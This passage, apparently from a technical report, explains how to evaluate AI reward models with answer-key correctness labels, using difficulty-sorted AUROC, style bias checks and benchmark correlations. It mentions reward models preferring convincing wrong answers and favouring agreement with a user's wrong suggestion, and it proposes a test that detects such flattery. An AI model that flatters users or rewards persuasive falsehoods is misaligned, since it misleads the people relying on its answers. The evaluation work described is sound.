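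People sometimes prefer a convincing wrong answer to a correct one, and a reward model trained on their labels may learn the same preference. An evaluator can catch this on a hard task that has an answer key, but not on a task that people can't check, because there is no key to compare the reward model's scores against.

Evidence from policy training also suggests that the benefits of rewarding correctness carry over only partly to open-ended writing. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) found that training with a correctness checker improved open-ended writing, but the gains levelled off whatever prompts were used. Training on chat prompts with a reward model, however, improved mathematics and code almost as much as training on mathematics with verified answers.

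An evaluator can partly test the assumption by sorting checkable problems by difficulty and computing a within-prompt AUROC for each level. If AUROC falls steadily as difficulty rises, that is a strong reason not to rely on the reward model for harder problems than those tested. If AUROC stays flat, the result is encouraging but covers only the levels tested. Different measures of difficulty rank problems differently, so the evaluator should repeat the test with more than one.

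### The case for correctness labels

Correctness labels are more consistent than human preferences and faster to collect. Two people with the same answer key will nearly always give a completion the same label, apart from the grading errors discussed earlier. Malik and colleagues chose accuracy-based tests partly because preference labels are subjective. A program can label thousands of completions in minutes, while Frick and colleagues needed six days of public voting to compare 12 language models.

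Correctness labels are also less prone to style bias than human votes. PPE's length rule agreed with more than half of human votes on hard prompts, but its average AUROC on the correctness tests was slightly below 0.5. Style bias can still affect correctness labels, as the Python problems showed.

Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 completions to prompts from seven tests. The models' average results across these tests had a correlation of 0.87 with their *RewardBench 2* averages, and factuality was the benchmark domain that best predicted the test results. This supports using correctness labels to predict correctness, since most of the seven tests grade correctness and none measures harmlessness.

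An answer key can also test for some kinds of bad conduct if the evaluator changes the prompts. For example, the evaluator can add a wrong suggestion to each question, sample new completions and grade them with the same key. If the reward model favours agreement with the user, its AUROC will be lower than on the original questions. This test needs only the extra completions. It can't detect flattery about a poem or a political opinion, which have no answer key, so those cases still need human raters.
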